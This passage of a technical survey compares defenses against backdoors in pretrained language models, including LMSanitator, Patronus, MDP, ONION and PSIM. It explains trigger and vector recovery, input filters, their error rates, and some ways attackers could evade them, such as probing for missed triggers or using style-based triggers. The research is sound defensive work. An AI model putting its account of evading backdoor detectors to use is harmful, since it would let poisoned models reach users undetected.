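*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) comes closer to what such a user needs. Its method is for models that generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps. After finding a trigger, the defender gives a frozen copy of the poisoned model a clean prompt and gives a second copy the same prompt with the trigger inserted. The defender then trains only the second copy's LoRA parameters until its predictions match those of the first. This repair stage requires no correct answers, clean model, or target label.

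A user may not need to search for a prompt that cancels the trigger. *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (2025) describes a defense that adds clean worked examples of the task to each query. Like PromptFix, it works through the prompt, but it uses ordinary text and needs no training or access to the model's weights.

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) searches for the trigger words of task-agnostic backdoors without specifying a label. It looks for words that move the backbone's output far from its usual position and make the outputs for different texts nearly identical. In a backdoored BERT model, the outputs for clean and triggered text had an average cosine similarity of 0.08, compared with 0.97 in a clean model. Patronus has to search through discrete words, and its repair retrains the backbone. LMSanitator avoids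 both by inverting the output vectors instead of the triggers.

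## Recovering the backdoor with a trainable prompt

A task-agnostic backdoor usually has a predefined vector (PV), though it may have no target label for PromptFix to search for. In LMSanitator, Wei and colleagues search for this vector by training a soft prompt until it triggers the backdoor and recording the output. They do not try to work out which word the prompt stands for.

An optimised embedding rarely matches a real word, but this matters little because any embedding that activates the backdoor should produce nearly the same PV. The backbone stays frozen, and the defender needs only ordinary, unlabelled sentences.

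### Turning two observations into losses

Wei and colleagues first poisoned a BERT model with POR and inserted different words into one sentence from SST-2. With 200 random words, the summary token's outputs stayed close together, but each trigger moved the output far away. They then inserted the same trigger into 200 different sentences, and the outputs, which had been widely scattered, became almost identical.

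The search turns each observation into a loss. It runs two frozen copies of the suspect backbone on the same text and inserts a soft prompt into the input of one copy. Let $F_{\text{tar}}(x)$ be the output with the prompt and $F_{\text{aux}}(x)$ the output without it. The distance loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{MSE}\big(F_{\text{tar}}(x),\,F_{\text{aux}}(x)\big)\big],$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two vectors. Reducing this loss drives the outputs apart, as a trigger would.

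The diversity loss rewards prompts that make different texts produce the same output. For a batch $\mathcal{B}$ of texts, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = -\,\text{Entropy}\big(\text{Stack}\{F_{\text{tar}}(x) : x \in \mathcal{B}\}^{\top}\big).$$

The formula stacks the output vectors and calculates the entropy of each coordinate across the batch. Entropy is highest when every text contributes an equal share. With four texts, equal shares of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.94. For the batches of 32 that Wei and colleagues used, the loss can't fall below $-\ln 32$, or about −3.466. They accept a candidate only if its diversity loss is at most about −3.446, so the outputs must be nearly identical.

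These two losses could lead the search back to the same PV again and again. Wei and colleagues therefore add a path loss, which depends on the candidate vectors $c_i$ recorded so far:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = -\max_i \text{MSE}(F_{\text{tar}},\,c_i).$$

The path loss is meant to push the output away from vectors already found. As printed, the formula uses the farthest recorded vector. Once two or more are recorded, the search could return to one and still have a low path loss because another is far away. Using the nearest vector would fit the purpose better, so the "max" may be a misprint. The term helped in practice. On BERT, the search found three distinct PVs in 53 rounds with the path loss, but only two in 1,000 rounds without it.

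The full objective adds the three losses, with weights of 1 for distance, 1 for diversity and 0.5 for path. Wei and colleagues tried different balances between distance and diversity, and equal weights missed the fewest backdoors.

### The search and its filters

The search runs in many short rounds:

1. Start a seven-token soft prompt from the embeddings of seven neighbouring entries in the vocabulary, using a different part of the vocabulary each time.
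2. Insert the prompt at a random position in the texts and train it for two passes over the data.
3. If the distance loss has not fallen below a threshold, abandon the round. Otherwise, train for two more passes, which is when most of the fall in the diversity loss occurs.
4. If the distance loss is still below the threshold, record the output vector and the prompt as a candidate.

The idea of restarting repeatedly comes from fuzz testing, in which security researchers feed a program many random inputs to find ones that make it fail. The restarts are necessary because most rounds find nothing. A basic version of the search converged only about once in 20 attempts when the larger RoBERTa model contained a single PV. The prompt is long enough for triggers of up to three words, since most words take one to three tokens. For longer triggers, Wei and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that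 a small part of the phrase often activates the backdoor.

The loss is also nearly flat over most of the search space, so small steps make little progress, while large ones overshoot once the prompt gets close to a PV. Wei and colleagues start with a high learning rate and divide it by 100 as soon as any entry of the gradient exceeds 0.005. With the smaller RoBERTa model, the search rarely converged without this adjustment, though it made little difference with the smaller BERT.

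Two rules then remove false candidates. The first discards a candidate if its prompt contains values outside the range of the model's embedding table, because such extreme values might distort the output of any model. The second discards a candidate if its diversity loss is too high, which means the prompt has moved the outputs far away but left them different from one another. This also happens in clean models. If any candidate survives both rules, LMSanitator classifies the backbone as backdoored.

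### Detecting a poisoned backbone

Wei and colleagues tested detection on 960 models, half of them clean, with 30 search rounds for each. The attacks were POR, NeuBA, BToP and a variant of POR for tasks such as finding names in text, which corrupts the output at every ordinary token. The table combines the results for the four attacks, with an overall accuracy of 92.8%.

| Backbone | Clean models flagged (of 120) | Backdoored models missed (of 120) | Accuracy (%) |
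|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large | 8 | 27 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa, base | 13 | 0 | 94.6 |
| BERT, large | 8 | 8 | 93.3 |
| BERT, base | 0 | 5 | 97.9 |

Most of the missed backdoors were in the larger RoBERTa model, and 24 of those 27 came from NeuBA or the POR variant. Wei and colleagues conclude that the search converges less easily on large models. They recommend more rounds for large models and fewer for small ones, where each extra round is another chance of a false alarm.

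The overall false-alarm rate was 6%, but it was 10% when the search examined the summary token, the output that ordinary classifiers use. These rates matter because poisoned models are probably rare. If 10 of 1,000 downloads had a backdoor, a search with the overall error rates would flag about nine of them and about 60 clean models. A positive result is therefore a reason to investigate a model or choose another one, but it isn't proof of an attack.

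The accuracy also depends on tuning that an ordinary user might find hard to repeat. Wei and colleagues found that the best thresholds and learning rate varied between architectures, so they poisoned five "shadow" models of each architecture with BToP and adjusted the settings on those. The distance loss had to fall to −0.5 on the smaller RoBERTa but only to −0.1 on the larger one. The settings carried over well to POR, where the search missed 2 of 120 models, but less well to NeuBA, where it missed 18. Someone with an unfamiliar backbone would have to create new shadow models or accept settings that may not suit it.

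Some false alarms may come from weaknesses that nobody planted. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AMDET, a similar search for the text encoders of image-text models such as CLIP. In these encoders, a trigger draws attention to itself and makes the vectors for all the tokens in a text unusually similar. AMDET trains a single inserted embedding to have the same effect. It also found such an embedding for OpenAI's official CLIP model, which presumably has no planted backdoor. With this embedding present, an image generator produced nearly the same picture for different prompts.

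Wang and colleagues separate these natural features from planted ones by the shape of the loss around the embedding, which is a smooth bowl for a planted feature and more irregular for a natural one. On 3,600 models, half of them backdoored, AMDET had an F1 score of 89.9% (which accounts for both missed backdoors and false alarms), and each scan took five to six minutes. But AMDET also compares the suspect model with a reference model that the defender assumes is clean, and in an ablation without this comparison, it detected no backdoors. A user who has only the suspect model could still use the loss-shape test, but it is unknown whether this would reduce LMSanitator's false alarms.

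### Finding all the vectors

One surviving candidate is enough to detect a backdoor, but a user who wants to keep the backbone needs to find as many PVs as possible. LMSanitator compares the model's output for each live input with the stored vectors, so a trigger could go undetected if the search missed its PV.

Wei and colleagues tested this longer search on 42 poisoned models of 12 types. After 1,000 rounds per model, they had recovered 239 of the 252 implanted PVs (94.8%). Stopping after 200 consecutive rounds without a new vector would have recovered 228. The search also worked on two poisoned models that NeuBA's creators had published on Hugging Face. It recovered all six PVs from the RoBERTa model and five of six from the BERT model, whose triggers were mathematical symbols such as "≈".

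The search also returned vectors that the attacker had not chosen. Wei and colleagues found that these were combinations of the implanted ones. The model produced one such vector when the text contained two triggers, "qt" and "pt". These extra vectors are still evidence of a backdoor, but the number of vectors found doesn't show how many triggers the attacker planted.

Wei and colleagues also ran PICCOLO, which searches for trigger words, 20 times on each of 12 models with six POR backdoors. It converged eight times and never found a true trigger. In the same number of rounds, LMSanitator found at least one true PV in every model and all six in the larger DeBERTa. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PICCOLO, which was designed for task-specific backdoors. Wei and colleagues also had to remove its final test of suspicious words, which assumes the backdoor is in the classifier's head. Still,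 the results show that a good search for task-specific triggers can fail on a task-agnostic backdoor.

On one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, checking a model for a backdoor takes much less time than finding all its PVs.

| Backbone | Detection, 30 rounds | Full search, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 7 minutes | 3 hours 25 minutes |
| RoBERTa, base | 6 minutes | 3 hours 40 minutes |
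| BERT, large | 16 minutes | 13 hours 40 minutes |
| RoBERTa, large | 16 minutes | 11 hours 12 minutes |
| XLNet, large | 44 minutes | 24 hours 22 minutes |

The user runs this search once for each backbone, and the stored vectors can then protect every add-on trained on it. But these backbones have at most a few hundred million parameters, and the search has to pass gradients through the whole model. It would take much longer on a model with billions of parameters unless the user had faster hardware.

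### Searching for the words instead

Patronus searches directly for the trigger words of task-agnostic backdoors. Besides the two observations behind LMSanitator, Zhao and colleagues use the fact that different triggers send the output to different places, so they search for several triggers at once, normally eight.

The method starts with random words as candidate triggers and inserts them into clean texts. This gives one group of texts for each candidate, plus a group without any. It then calculates a contrastive loss, which is low when outputs from the same group are similar and outputs from different groups are not:

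$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i}\exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)} .$$

Here $z_i$ is the backbone's output for text $i$ scaled to length 1, $P(i)$ contains the other texts in the same group, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The search changes only the candidate words and keeps the model fixed, although contrastive losses are usually used to train a model.

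To choose a new word, Patronus uses a technique called HotFlip. If $e_t$ is the embedding of the current candidate and $e_w$ that of a possible replacement, the change in the loss is roughly

$$(e_w - e_t)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_t}\mathcal{L} .$$

A single gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The estimate may be poor when the two embeddings are far apart, so the more thorough version of the search calculates the actual loss for the five most promising replacements. It keeps the three best trigger combinations as it goes. A faster, greedy version chooses each replacement separately. After each round, the method excludes the triggers it has found and searches again.

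Patronus has a second mode for triggers that the tokenizer splits into pieces, such as "pulchritude". This mode chooses from 7,000 whole words, as PICCOLO does.

Finally, the method checks each candidate word using the cosine similarity of the model's outputs. It accepts the word as a trigger if inserting it lowers the similarity between the outputs for the original and modified text below 0.4 and raises the similarity between the outputs for different texts above 0.9. In one poisoned BERT model, these similarities were about 0 and 1 for the trigger "ak", and 0.93 and 0.72 for the harmless word "housemates". Using the same cut-offs, the method classified words with 95.3% accuracy on GPT-Neo, a generative model with 1.3 billion parameters.

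Patronus found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models and flagged none of 15 clean ones. The detection result is strong, but 15 models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 6% of clean models, as LMSanitator did, would have about a 39% chance of flagging none of the 15.

The user also has to run both modes, because Patronus missed every POR backdoor Zhao and colleagues tried when they used the single-token mode on whole-word triggers, or the reverse. Neither mode covers triggers based on writing style, which have no fixed word to find. Zhao and colleagues argue that simple monitoring could catch these triggers because the model represents texts rewritten in one style unusually similarly, but they did not test this.

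Finding every trigger was harder than finding one. The table gives the share of implanted triggers that each method recovered, followed by the total search time for 30 models. POR-1 and POR-2 are versions of POR that arrange the PVs in different patterns.

| Trigger type and attack | Patronus, thorough | Patronus, greedy | LMSanitator, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token, NeuBA | 100%, 12 h | 93%, 2 h | 90%, 20 h |
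| Single token, POR-1 | 100%, 31 h | 89%, 4 h | 92%, 104 h |
| Single token, POR-2 | 99%, 32 h | 94%, 4 h | 93%, 84 h |
| Whole word, NeuBA | 86%, 15 h | 78%, 3 h | 76%, 24 h |
| Whole word, POR-1 | 77%, 31 h | 59%, 5 h | 61%, 60 h |
| Whole word, POR-2 | 84%, 32 h | 65%, 5 h | 70%, 49 h |

For the last column, Zhao and colleagues rebuilt LMSanitator's search to look for words, so that both methods would produce the same kind of answer. This removed the continuous search that LMSanitator was designed around, so the column does not show how the published version performs. The comparison suggests that Patronus is better at finding trigger words, but it can't show whether searching for words is better than searching for vectors.

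### Whether tuning spoils the stored vectors

Zhao and colleagues have a more basic objection to LMSanitator. Fine-tuning leaves the trigger word unchanged but alters the model's weights and therefore its outputs, so a PV recovered from the original backbone may no longer match what the tuned model produces. They call this the parameter shift problem and consider it a critical flaw in defenses that rely on outputs.

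The objection is sound for a user who retrains the backbone. But Wei and colleagues designed LMSanitator for prompt tuning, and in their tests prompt tuning left the outputs for triggered text close to the PV. The tests of Patronus on later tasks fine-tune the backbone and omit LMSanitator's filter, so they provide no evidence that the filter fails when the backbone is frozen.

Freezing the backbone does not keep its outputs entirely constant, because the add-on also changes them. LMSanitator's filter worked better with P-tuning than with P-tuning v2, which trains more parameters, although the attacks also differed. The problem could be greater with RoRA or Obliviate, which deliberately make the add-on stronger. Moving an output away from the PV should usually weaken the backdoor as well, but the output might move far enough to escape the filter and still receive the attacker's label. None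 of these papers tests LMSanitator's filter with RoRA or Obliviate. A user could first run each input through the backbone without the add-on, where the stored vectors still apply, but this roughly doubles inference time.

### Which remedies keep the backbone frozen

Once Patronus has found the triggers, it offers one remedy that leaves the model unchanged and two that retrain it. The first, input monitoring, checks incoming text against the list of triggers and blocks any match before it reaches the model. It works with any add-on and requires almost no computation.

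However, its protection depends on how complete the list is. Even the thorough search missed between 14% and 23% of whole-word triggers. For a model with six triggers, it would miss about one on average, and an attacker who can query the finished service could find it by trying all six.

The list may also contain words that the attacker never chose. The researchers had implanted only about 53% of the triggers that Patronus flagged in backdoored models, and 41% of the single-token ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rest to side effects of planting several triggers together, much like the extra vectors that LMSanitator finds. Blocking these words is useful if they activate the backdoor, as some may, but the filter would also reject legitimate messages if the words are common. Zhao and colleagues report no separate results for input monitoring, so we don't know how it affects the ASR or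 how much legitimate text it rejects.

The other two remedies are forms of adversarial training. Adversarial fine-tuning, like the repair stage of DBS, trains the model to give the correct label even when a recovered trigger is present. Adversarial pre-training makes the backbone's outputs for triggered texts match those for the same texts without the trigger, using a frozen copy as a reference to preserve its normal behaviour. On a BERT model poisoned with POR-2 and tuned on SST-2, these methods reduced the ASR from 99.55% to 10.16% and 8.96%. A clean model misclassified 8.02% of the same triggered texts, so little of the backdoor's effect remained.

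Adversarial pre-training could still suit some PEFT users because, like RECIPE, it retrains the backbone only once. For the smaller BERT model, it took three passes of about five and a half minutes each on a data-centre graphics card. It would take much more computation for a model with billions of parameters, where freezing the backbone saves the most.

A user could also adapt adversarial fine-tuning by using the triggered texts to train only the add-on. These texts contain the information about the trigger that clean data lack. Zhao and colleagues did not test this version, and a small add-on might be unable to cancel several triggers at once.

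## Filtering inputs by similarity

A filter checks each input when it reaches the finished model and leaves both the backbone and the add-on unchanged. LMSanitator's filter compares the model's output with the predefined vectors (PVs) that its search recovered. MDP, a defense from 2023, instead compares the model's output with its outputs for a few labelled examples. ONION, the oldest of the three, examines only the input text.

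### Counting matching signs

Wei and colleagues check the tuned model's output to avoid running each input a second time through the backbone without the add-on. This check adds only about 11% to inference time.

The add-on shifts this output, so it no longer equals the PV. However, in a RoBERTa model poisoned with POR, the output for triggered text still had the same pattern of positive and negative entries as the PV after prompt tuning. The monitor therefore reduces each stored PV to its signs, so that (0.5, 0.1, −0.7) becomes (+, +, −), and counts how many of them the output matches:

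$$N_{\text{match}} = \sum_{n=1}^{d} \mathbf{1}\{\text{sign}(F_n) = \text{sign}(\text{PV}_n)\} .$$

Here $F_n$ is entry $n$ of the output, $d$ is the number of entries, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the signs agree and 0 otherwise. The monitor flags the input if the count exceeds $0.8d$ for any stored PV. The add-on can stretch or shrink the entries without affecting the count, which depends only on their signs.

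In the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa, $d$ is 768 and the threshold is 614.4, so an input needs at least 615 matches to be flagged. If the signs of a clean output were random, like 768 coin tosses, the count would average 384 with a standard deviation of about 13.9. A count of 615 is more than 16 standard deviations above that average, and Wei and colleagues give its probability as $1.1 \times 10^{-66}$.

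In the tests of Patronus, Zhao and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.64 between a clean BERT model's outputs for different texts, and 0.69 for a backdoored model. Random vectors of this length would have a similarity close to zero. Much of the output is therefore the same regardless of the text, and many entries probably have the same sign for most texts. A PV that shares those signs, by chance or because the attacker chose them, will match clean text more than half the time.

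Wei and colleagues found that an attacker who knew the usual signs could raise the chance of a match to at most 0.75 per entry. The count then averages 576 with a standard deviation of 12, so the threshold is only 3.2 standard deviations away. The probability of a false alarm rises to $5.2 \times 10^{-4}$, or about one clean text in 1,900. With six such PVs, the probability could reach one in 320.

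Even this calculation assumes that the entries vary independently. If they changed sign together in groups of eight, there would be only 96 independent signs, and with a 0.75 chance of each matching, the chance of a false alarm would be about 14%. This example is hypothetical, but it shows why the very small theoretical probabilities are not a reliable guide to a real model. The measured match rates are better evidence. In most of Wei and colleagues' tests, clean texts had rates below 0.7 and triggered texts had rates above 0.9. In the four settings they plotted, the 0.8 threshold flagged no clean text.

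### Removing the trigger

When the monitor flags a text, LMSanitator tries to delete the trigger so that the model can still classify the rest. It removes the first word, runs the model again and repeats the count. If the output no longer matches a PV, the user gets the model's label for the shortened text. Otherwise, LMSanitator puts the word back and removes the next one. If removing one word at a time fails, it tries every pair of neighbouring words, then every group of three, up to a set maximum. Each time, it deletes all copies of the suspected words, so it can also remove a trigger that appears more than once.

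Every attempt requires a full run of the model. A 20-word text with a three-word trigger may need 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 runs, and a 500-word text may need 1,497. The number of runs is roughly proportional to the length of the trigger times the length of the text. Clean texts rarely need this many runs, but an attacker could slow a service down by sending long texts with triggers.

The search may also fail if a text contains two different triggers far apart. Deleting one leaves the other active, and only a very long window would cover both. The published pseudocode returns no label when every window fails, so the user would have to reject the text, but the attacker still wouldn't get the label they wanted.

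### How well the monitor works

Wei and colleagues tested the monitor in 72 settings, combining four backbones, six classification tasks and three pairs of attack and add-on. The ASR, again by the any-trigger count, fell below 5% in 50 settings and below 1% in 40. Each row of the table covers 24 settings.

| Attack and add-on | Mean ASR before (%) | Mean ASR after (%) | Settings below 5% | Settings below 1% |
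|---|---|---|---|---|
| BToP, P-tuning | 97.6 | 1.3 | 23 | 22 |
| POR, P-tuning v2 | 81.7 | 2.5 | 20 | 15 |
| NeuBA, P-tuning v2 | 72.0 | 8.7 | 7 | 3 |

The monitor was least effective against NeuBA. Its worst result was for the smaller BERT on Yelp-5, a task of predicting reviewers' star ratings, where the ASR fell only from 81.00% to 37.13%. Wei and colleagues suspect that NeuBA also maps some clean sentences to a PV, so that adding a trigger produces a different vector that isn't in the stored set. As evidence, they note that NeuBA noticeably lowered clean accuracy on Yelp-5 and on RTE, a logical entailment task. But a drop in clean accuracy doesn't reliably predict that the monitor will fail. BToP lowered the larger RoBERTa's clean accuracy on Yelp-5 by 11 points, a larger drop than NeuBA caused in any model, and the monitor still reduced the ASR from 99.59% to zero.

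Wei and colleagues attribute the better results with P-tuning to its training fewer parameters, but all those tests used the BToP attack, which could also explain the difference. NeuBA and POR used the same add-on, so the gap between their results must come from the attacks.

These figures measure only LMSanitator's monitor, because Wei and colleagues added to the stored set any implanted PVs that the search had missed. They argue that an attacker doesn't know which PVs the defender has found. However, an attacker who can query the service could find out by trying each trigger. The full search missed 13 PVs in its own test, so between 3 and 13 of the 42 models had at least one trigger that the monitor might not recognise.

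Wei and colleagues also tested a variant of POR on two tasks of finding names in text, again with P-tuning v2. On CoNLL04, the defense cut the ASR from 70–86% to below 1% on all four backbones. On OntoNotes 5.0, which has more types of name, the ASR stayed above 14% on both BERT models. A trigger still lowered the larger BERT model's F1 score by 61.5 points, compared with 85.6 points without the defense. Wei and colleagues suspect that the trigger changed the output in these cases without bringing it close to the PV, so the monitor found no match.

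### Masking words at random

*Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) introduces masking-differential prompting (MDP), which, unlike LMSanitator's monitor, doesn't need the backdoor to have a fixed output vector. MDP is for models that classify a text by filling in a blank, and for users with only a few labelled examples, typically 16 per label.

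MDP relies on the trigger's control over the output. Hiding the trigger should change the output sharply, usually much more than hiding a few words of an ordinary text does.

1. Run the model on each labelled example and store the probability it gives to every word that could fill the blank. These stored distributions, $a^{(i)}$, are the anchors.
2. Run the model on the new text to get its distribution $k$, and calculate how far $k$ is from each anchor using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(k \,\|\, a^{(i)}) = \sum_v k_v \log (k_v / a^{(i)}_v)$, where $v$ runs over the vocabulary.
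3. Mask about 20% of the text's words at random and calculate the divergences again.
4. Compare the two lists of divergences using Kendall's rank correlation.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with 50 random masks, and reject the text if the correlation varies by more than a threshold $\gamma$.

Across all pairs of anchors, Kendall's correlation measures how often masking changes which of the two is closer. It is 1 if no pair has changed order and −1 if every pair has. It does not depend on the exact divergences, so a general shift in the output has little effect as long as the same anchors remain the closest.

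For example, a one-word trigger would be hidden in about 10 of the 50 trials. If the correlation were −0.5 in those trials and 0.9 in the other 40, its standard deviation would be 0.56. A clean text whose correlation stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 would have a standard deviation of at most 0.1. These invented numbers illustrate why MDP uses the variation in the correlation rather than its average. To widen the gap, the user can train the prompt with an extra loss term that rewards similar outputs for clean text with and without masks.

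The paper's theoretical analysis uses a simpler version with one anchor, two possible output words and one masked word at a time. In a text of $n$ words with a one-word trigger, only one of the $n$ masked copies loses the trigger. If that changes the divergence by $\Delta$, the standard deviation across the copies is $\Delta\sqrt{n-1}/n$. The attacker avoids detection only if

$$\Delta \le \frac{n}{\sqrt{n-1}}\,\gamma ,$$

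which limits how strongly the trigger can control the output. The limit is looser for long texts, at $4.25\gamma$ for 17 words and $10.1\gamma$ for 101. The practical version should avoid this weakness by masking a fixed share of the words, which hides a one-word trigger about equally often in long and short texts.

### What MDP depends on

The main tests used the larger RoBERTa, five classification datasets and five attacks. The researchers set the threshold so that MDP would reject about 5% of clean training examples. The table gives the percentage of triggered texts that each filter missed, averaged over the datasets. LWP, EP and SOS are three of the attacks used to test PromptFix.

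| Attack | MDP | MDP without anchors | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 4.6 | 53.1 | 20.7 |
| InSent | 6.7 | 69.5 | 30.9 |
| LWP | 5.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 |
| EP | 5.7 | 47.7 | 9.0 |
| SOS | 2.5 | 54.9 | 55.2 |

STRIP and RAP, the other two filters in the comparison, missed an average of 81% and 49% of poisoned inputs, respectively. In the paper's results, ONION had a lower miss rate than MDP in 3 of the 25 tests, all with EP or LWP, although the paper's text describes MDP's rate as the lowest in every test.

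MDP did best against SOS, an attack that mostly survived PromptFix. SOS needs all its trigger words at once, so masking any one of them should disable it. With three trigger words and 20% masking, that would happen in about half of the trials, which makes the correlation vary as much as possible.

The labelled examples are essential to these results. The version without anchors, which measures how much masking changes the model's confidence in its predicted label, missed more than half of the triggered texts on average. MDP missed steadily fewer as the number of examples per label increased from 4 to 64, though 16 were usually enough. The type of prompt also mattered, and MDP missed about 21% of triggered texts when prompts were made of ordinary words instead of trainable vectors.

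The examples also determine the threshold. A two-label task with 16 examples per label has 32 in all, so a 5% allowance covers only one or two of them. Even so, MDP's false-alarm rate on test data was surprisingly close to 5% in almost every test. The researchers chose each filter's settings by grid search and don't explain how a user without triggered texts could do the same. The paper also leaves unclear whether the backbone stayed frozen, because it describes a user who leaves the backbone's weights unchanged but refers to "prompt-based fine-tuning" in the results.

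MDP requires more computation than LMSanitator's monitor in everyday use because it runs the model 50 extra times on every text. It also rejects about one legitimate text in 20 and does not recover the right label for the texts it rejects.

### Deleting improbable words

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed a filter that doesn't use the suspect model at all. An inserted trigger such as "mn" usually makes a sentence less fluent, so ONION looks for words that the sentence reads better without. It measures fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the words of a text low probabilities. Let $p_0$ be the perplexity of the whole text under GPT-2 and $p_i$ the perplexity without word $i$. The suspicion score of that word is

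$$f_i = p_0 - p_i .$$

ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier. The user can choose the threshold by lowering it as far as possible while keeping accuracy on clean data acceptable.

In Qi and colleagues' examples, the triggers "mn" and "tq" scored 148.78 and 211.49, but some harmless words also scored highly. In the sentence "The movie exists for its soccer action and its fine acting", "soccer" scored 86.90, slightly more than the trigger "mb" in another review. When they tested a BERT model with a BadNet backdoor on SST-2, ONION removed about 76% of the trigger words, and 44% of the words it deleted were harmless. The attack succeeded every time the trigger remained and 18% of the time when ONION removed it.

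Across several attacks, datasets and models, ONION reduced the ASR by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about 1 point. It was weaker against InSent, which inserts a whole sentence. On SST-2, the ASR of InSent on BERT fell only from 100% to 75.6%, probably because deleting a single word from a fluent sentence barely lowers the perplexity.

Later tests have been less favorable. Wei and colleagues compared their monitor with a simplified ONION that deletes any word whose removal lowers perplexity.

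| Task, attack and backbone | No defense, ASR (%) | LMSanitator, ASR (%) | ONION, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, BToP, RoBERTa base | 100.0 | 0.6 | 35.7 |
| RTE, POR, RoBERTa base | 99.0 | 8.4 | 36.1 |
| Yelp-5, POR, RoBERTa large | 86.7 | 23.6 | 66.3 |
| RTE, NeuBA, BERT large | 11.1 | 9.7 | 10.1 |

ONION lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points on average, while LMSanitator lowered it by less than 0.1. However, LMSanitator had a complete set of PVs, which ONION doesn't need. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on a fully fine-tuned BERT with a POR backdoor, ONION reduced accuracy on SST-2 from 92.09% to 78.90% and still left an ASR of 61.15%. It isn't clear why accuracy fell so much more than in Qi and colleagues' original tests, where BERT lost at most about 4 points on SST-2 even with the threshold set to zero.

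ONION can also reject a suspicious text instead of editing it. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) treats a large change in perplexity as a sign that the whole text is poisoned. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used ONION this way on prompts for newer chat models. It rejected 72.10% of triggered prompts and accepted 94.39% of clean ones, taking about 14 milliseconds per prompt. The backdoors were in LoRA adapters rather than the backbones, but their location doesn't affect a filter that uses only the text.

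ONION has little to detect when the trigger is not an inserted word. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that it struggles with triggers based on sentence structure or word substitution. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes an attack that uses an emotional writing style as its trigger. After ONION edited the texts, the attack still had a success rate of at least 98.25% on AG News and 100% on TREC, a question classification dataset.

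### A stable reference and a distinctive output

A similarity filter needs a reference that still matches the model in use. LMSanitator records its PVs before tuning, so a strong add-on can make them less accurate. MDP records its anchors with the tuned prompt in place. If the user trains a new prompt, they can replace the anchors by running the model once on each labelled example, but they should also set the threshold again.

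The reference should also vary little between clean texts. Obidov and colleagues provide evidence for this with LoRAScan, a filter for poisoned LoRA adapters. LoRAScan measures the vectors that the matrix $A$ produces for each token and checks for sudden spikes. Using 40 clean prompts, it selects the 5% of LoRA updates in which this measurement varies least. It caught 98.49% of triggered prompts when it monitored only these updates, and 81.24% when it monitored all of them. However, the method may not work for an inherited backdoor, because there is no evident reason why an add-on trained on clean data would produce such spikes.

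Filtering also requires the outputs for triggered text to be distinctive. In Zhao and colleagues' backdoored BERT model, outputs for different triggered texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with one another and were far from the outputs for clean text. A threshold could easily separate the two groups, unless the attacker deliberately scatters the triggered outputs.

A task-specific backdoor doesn't have to leave such a gap. It only has to move the representation of a positive review into the region where the model represents ordinary negative reviews, so there may be no unusual vector to recover. MDP can still detect this kind of backdoor because it measures how the output changes when words are masked. This works only if masking disables the trigger in some trials but not in others. A trigger based on writing style might survive every mask because it is spread over the whole text,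 and the MDP tests included no triggers based on style or sentence structure.

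## Filtering inputs by confidence

A confidence filter needs only the probability that a model gives to its predicted label, so it doesn't require the stored reference that a similarity filter uses for comparison. Attackers train a task-specific backdoor until the trigger produces the target label almost every time, so the model is usually close to certain of that label when the trigger is present. Zhao and colleagues, who also measured how well backdoors survive PEFT, use this certainty in a defense called the Poisoned Sample Identification Module (PSIM).

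High confidence alone is not a reliable sign of a poisoned input, because a good classifier also assigns high confidence to most clean text. PSIM therefore measures confidence with a second add-on, which the user trains to give low confidence on clean text.

### A second add-on with random labels

The method has four steps:

1. Copy the clean training set and replace every label with a random one.
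2. Train a second add-on with these labels on the same poisoned backbone. Zhao and colleagues normally use P-tuning.
3. Run each incoming text through the backbone with the second add-on and note the highest probability it gives to any label.
4. If that probability exceeds a threshold $\gamma$, reject the text. Otherwise, classify it with the ordinary add-on.

Random labels teach the second add-on to hedge. Suppose there are two equally likely labels and the add-on gives "positive" a probability of $p$. Its expected loss is

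$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. With $L$ labels, the best answer is $1/L$ for each. The training texts contain no triggers, so the backdoor should survive this training for the same reason that it survives ordinary tuning.

For example, suppose that the ordinary model scores "positive" 3.5 points above "negative" for a glowing film review, and that the trigger "mn" adds 6 points to "negative". With two labels, a lead of $m$ points corresponds to a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so the model labels the clean review "positive" with 97% confidence. It labels the triggered review "negative" with 92% confidence, which would be unremarkable for a clean text. If training with random labels shrinks the review's own lead to 0.2 points, the second add-on's confidence is 55% on the clean review and 99.7% on the triggered one, so a threshold of 70% separates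 them. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the second add-on leaves the trigger's 6 points intact.

The random labels should be equally common. If 80% of the texts share a label and the user only shuffles the existing labels, the second add-on can learn to give that label a probability of 80% for every text. A threshold of 70% would reject every text. Zhao and colleagues say only that they reset the labels at random.

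### Results on task-specific backdoors

The table shows SST-2 results for models that the attacker poisoned with IMDB reviews and the user then tuned with P-tuning. Each cell gives the percentage without PSIM, then with it.

| Backbone and attack | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, BadNet | 92.14 → 90.17 | 99.30 → 4.95 |
| BERT, InSent | 92.86 → 86.76 | 99.26 → 17.38 |
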